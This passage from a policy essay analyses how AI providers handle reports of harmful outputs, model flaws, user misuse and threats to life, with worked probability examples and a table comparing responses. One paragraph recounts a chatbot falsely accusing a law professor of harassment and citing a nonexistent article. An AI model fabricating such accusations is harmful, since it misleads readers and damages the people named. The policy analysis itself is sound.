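The chance that a sanctioned user is innocent depends on who reaches a third notice, so even a correct figure for the chance of three false notices would not give it. Suppose that 1,000 people who misuse a chatbot get a first notice, 100 of them get a second and 10 get a third, making 1,110 accurate notices. Another 20 people have done nothing wrong, but each has a former partner who reports them three times, and 11 more innocent people get one mistaken notice each. Of the 1,181 notices, 71 are false, or 6%. But 20 of the 30 people who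 reach a third notice are innocent, because most guilty users stop or escape detection while the former partners keep reporting.

A user may also reach the limit too early. If errors are independent, about 17% of users sanctioned after three notices would have at least one false notice, and so fewer real violations than the rule requires. Even three accurate notices can lead to a sanction against the wrong party, such as a firm whose access key a thief used.

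A provider can avoid some of these mistakes by counting sources instead of notices. Three complaints from one sender would count as one, and a sanction would require either a second, unconnected source or evidence in the provider's own logs. This would not stop an organised campaign, such as the one described against the dissident Hui Bo. Thousands of reports from different accounts can look independent, so someone still has to examine the evidence before a serious sanction.

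### The responses compared

For each kind of report, the next table rates how much trouble each response causes on each measure, from low to high. The ratings are judgements, and several could change if someone measured them.

| Report and response | False notices | Chilling effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful output:** forward to the person who posted it | Low: a mistaken notice removes nothing | High: victims may stay silent if their abuser will see the complaint | High: the victim bears it while the image stays up |
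| **Harmful output:** remove | Medium: a lawful image disappears until an appeal succeeds | Medium: hostile reports can make people post less lawful work | Low: software can hide an image, and staff check only disputed cases |
| **Harmful output:** strikes | High: mistaken reports can add up to a closed account | High: users risk all their lawful posts as well | Medium: staff must recheck old reports before a sanction |
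| **Model flaw:** forward to the companies affected | Low: each company can test the claim | Low: the report accuses no user | Medium: each company has to reproduce the flaw |
| **Model flaw:** block the prompt or change the model | Medium: an unnecessary filter also stops harmless requests | Low: users meet refusals but no threats | High: a repair affects everyone and needs testing |
| **Model flaw:** strikes against the tester | High: a researcher's logs look like an abuser's | High: researchers may stop testing or reporting | High: the company loses warnings it needs |
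| **Misuse by a user:** forward to the user | Low: an innocent user gets only a letter | Medium: a personal warning can frighten people out of lawful activity | Low: software can match and send a standard form |
| **Misuse by a user:** delete the outputs | Medium: an innocent user may lose work | Medium: users may avoid sensitive but lawful subjects | Low: deletion is cheap, but the user may have copies |
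| **Misuse by a user:** strikes | High: an innocent user may lose an account | High: users fear losing a tool they depend on | High: each serious sanction needs a review |

Removal has the best ratings for published images, and forwarding has the best ratings for flaws and misuse. But forwarding may not stop a determined criminal, so the provider needs a further step in misuse cases. Strikes alone never rate well, because they penalize the whole account, which makes every mistake in the underlying reports more harmful.

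### One entrance, several routes

A provider could offer a single form on which people first choose whether they are reporting published material, the model's behaviour or a person's conduct. Other industries organise reporting in different ways. Wei and Heim report that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, while MedWatch, the US reporting system for medicines, keeps one main system with several forms. The MedWatch arrangement seems easier for a parent who doesn't know which office deals with fake images.

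A provider should still accept reports by other routes. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

When one report involves a harmful image, a flaw in the AI system and a person who misused it, the form should create a separate case for each. If a pupil describes the trick that a classmate used to make a fake nude of her, the company that holds the image can hide it within hours, and engineers can work on blocking the trick. A decision about the classmate can wait for evidence. Someone who triggers a flaw in good faith and reports it should not get a strike on their account.

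### Published images and false claims

The decision rule favours removing a published intimate image as soon as the person shown, or someone acting for them, states that the person shown did not consent. The platform would then notify the poster without naming the victim, and restore the image if an appeal showed that the report was wrong.

However, some false reports succeed if the picture is down for only a day or two. A politician could report an embarrassing but lawful photograph just before an election, and restoring it after the vote would undo very little of the damage. C could then be larger than H, and the threshold above 50%. The platform should have a person review the picture before removing it when the report concerns a matter of public debate and the picture is not evidently intimate. This exception should depend on what the picture shows, since a politician can also be the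 victim of a fake nude.

Requiring a platform to stop removed material from being posted again is harder to justify for most material. Angelopoulos and Smet reject a general "stay-down" duty because a platform would have to examine everything its users post, which is expensive for small companies and catches lawful material. They make an exception for images of child sexual abuse. Blocking only identical copies of an image that a victim has reported is less intrusive than a general search, but the platform still has to compare every new upload with a list of reported images.

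False statements that a user has published about named people need a slower procedure. Angelopoulos and Smet recommend Japan's approach of asking the user first and waiting a week. They note that the United Kingdom has a similar procedure for defamation. Lithuania allows only three days for a reply, but lets the host ask an official body for guidance before deciding.

Waiting makes no sense when the false statement is in a chatbot's private answer, because no user wrote it or can defend it. A duty to block the specific claim, as Volokh suggests, fits better. Zhang objects that such errors do little harm because readers can check them, and gives the example of ChatGPT's false accusation of sexual harassment against a US law professor, which cited a nonexistent newspaper article. But an employer may reject an applicant after reading such an answer without checking or mentioning it, and the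 applicant then cannot correct it. A blocking rule can also cause problems, as the filter on Brian Hood's name showed.

### Flaws

Flaw reports should go to every company whose model may share the weakness. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI for this purpose, but it relies on the companies' goodwill, and a company can send a report to a queue that nobody reads.

A law could require each recipient to acknowledge a reproducible report and give a reason if it decides not to act. China goes further for illegal content, since Article 14 of its generative AI rules requires providers to correct the model as well as remove the content. *The Law of Stop* (2026) also quotes Article 21, which lets regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, where no other law sets a penalty. Article 14 is the closest existing rule to a duty to repair,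 but the same rules cover political content, so an outsider's complaint could push a company to censor lawful criticism more thoroughly.

A duty to answer could also overwhelm recipients with reports. The curl project's experience shows how much time invalid reports can take, and AI agents make it easy to send the same claim to a dozen companies. The duty should therefore begin only when the recipient's software has triggered the flaw or the sender has supplied enough trials to show that it is real. This would exclude some genuine reporters who lack the skill to provide such evidence. Trained intermediaries, such as the security bodies that already coordinate software flaws, could help them but would need funding.

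### Users who misuse a model

For most misuse reports, the provider would first check its logs for supporting evidence, then send a warning through the deployer, which knows the customer. The warning would expire after a stated period, and the user could see the reported conduct and reply before losing access. Serious sanctions would need approval from someone who had not made the accusation. The Conseil d'État similarly allowed French warnings but required independent approval for the later step.

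The number of accounts is a serious obstacle to this plan. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million in six months and could not have had a person review each one. But C is much smaller for some bans than for others. An account opened an hour ago with a stolen card has no saved work to lose, so software can close it and let the user appeal. A firm's account, or one with years of saved work, should get a human review first. This rule would give new users, including innocent ones, weaker protection, and criminals would have a reason to buy old accounts.

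A provider should be able to delay a warning that would tip off a criminal, but a reviewer should approve the delay and set its end date. No Canadian evidence shows how many people a forwarded warning stops. The argument for warning users first is that a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken restriction. If providers found that most warned users continued, they would have to move to restrictions sooner.

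### Threats to life

A provider should send a credible threat to life to the police without warning the user or waiting for a second report. The reporting form should also tell people to call the emergency services if the danger is immediate, because those services may respond faster than the provider.

The decision rule supports a low threshold here, but its level depends on how the police respond. In the earlier invented example, reviewers referred 204 people to the police and four of them would have attacked someone, so p was about 2%. Suppose preventing an attack is worth 10,000 units. If a referral leads to a phone call that does 100 units of harm to an innocent person, the threshold is about 1%, and the provider should refer. If armed officers arrive instead and do 500 units of harm, the threshold is nearly 5%, and the provider should not refer.

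H must also include only the harm that the referral prevents. If the police could stop only one attack in five, H would fall to 2,000 and the threshold for a phone call would rise to nearly 5%, so even a call would not be justified. A check of police records that did only 20 units of harm would still be justified, because its threshold would be about 1%. No one knows how many attacks a referral would prevent, which is the main weakness in the case for referring more users. Posner's version of the formula lets a judge add harm to third parties, which here would include people who stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts and so miss a chance to get help.

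The lower the threshold for reporting, the more the police's first response has to resemble a records check or a call. A provider cannot control that response, but it can tell the police how confident it is, include only the relevant messages, and ask what happened so that it can improve its estimate of p.

### Who pays and who is punished

Victims should be able to report without a fee, an account or a lawyer. A form this open will also attract automated reports, and the identity checks needed to limit bulk senders would deter victims who fear exposure.

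Organisations that send reports in bulk can bear more of the cost. In Posner's case, the company that won the injunction had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the other side if the injunction proved wrong. A commercial firm that files thousands of notices could pay a much smaller deposit to compensate wrongly accused users. A hotline for child abuse images could not afford the same terms, so vetted public-interest bodies would need an exemption. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) expects trusted flaggers, along with automated detection, to play an important part in reducing the risks of language models. Their status should depend on regular checks of sampled reports, because approval alone did not prevent careless copyright notices.

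Penalties should apply only to people who knowingly make false reports or repeat a mistake after a warning. As the *Lenz* case showed, few such penalties would succeed. They could also be abused, for example by a violent former partner who threatens to report a genuine victim for bad faith unless she withdraws her complaint. So a company should not impose a penalty merely because it rejected a report or the accused user won an appeal. It can move a doubtful sender's next report to a slower queue, unless that report concerns an intimate image or a threat to life. It can leave fines to a court that has heard both sides.
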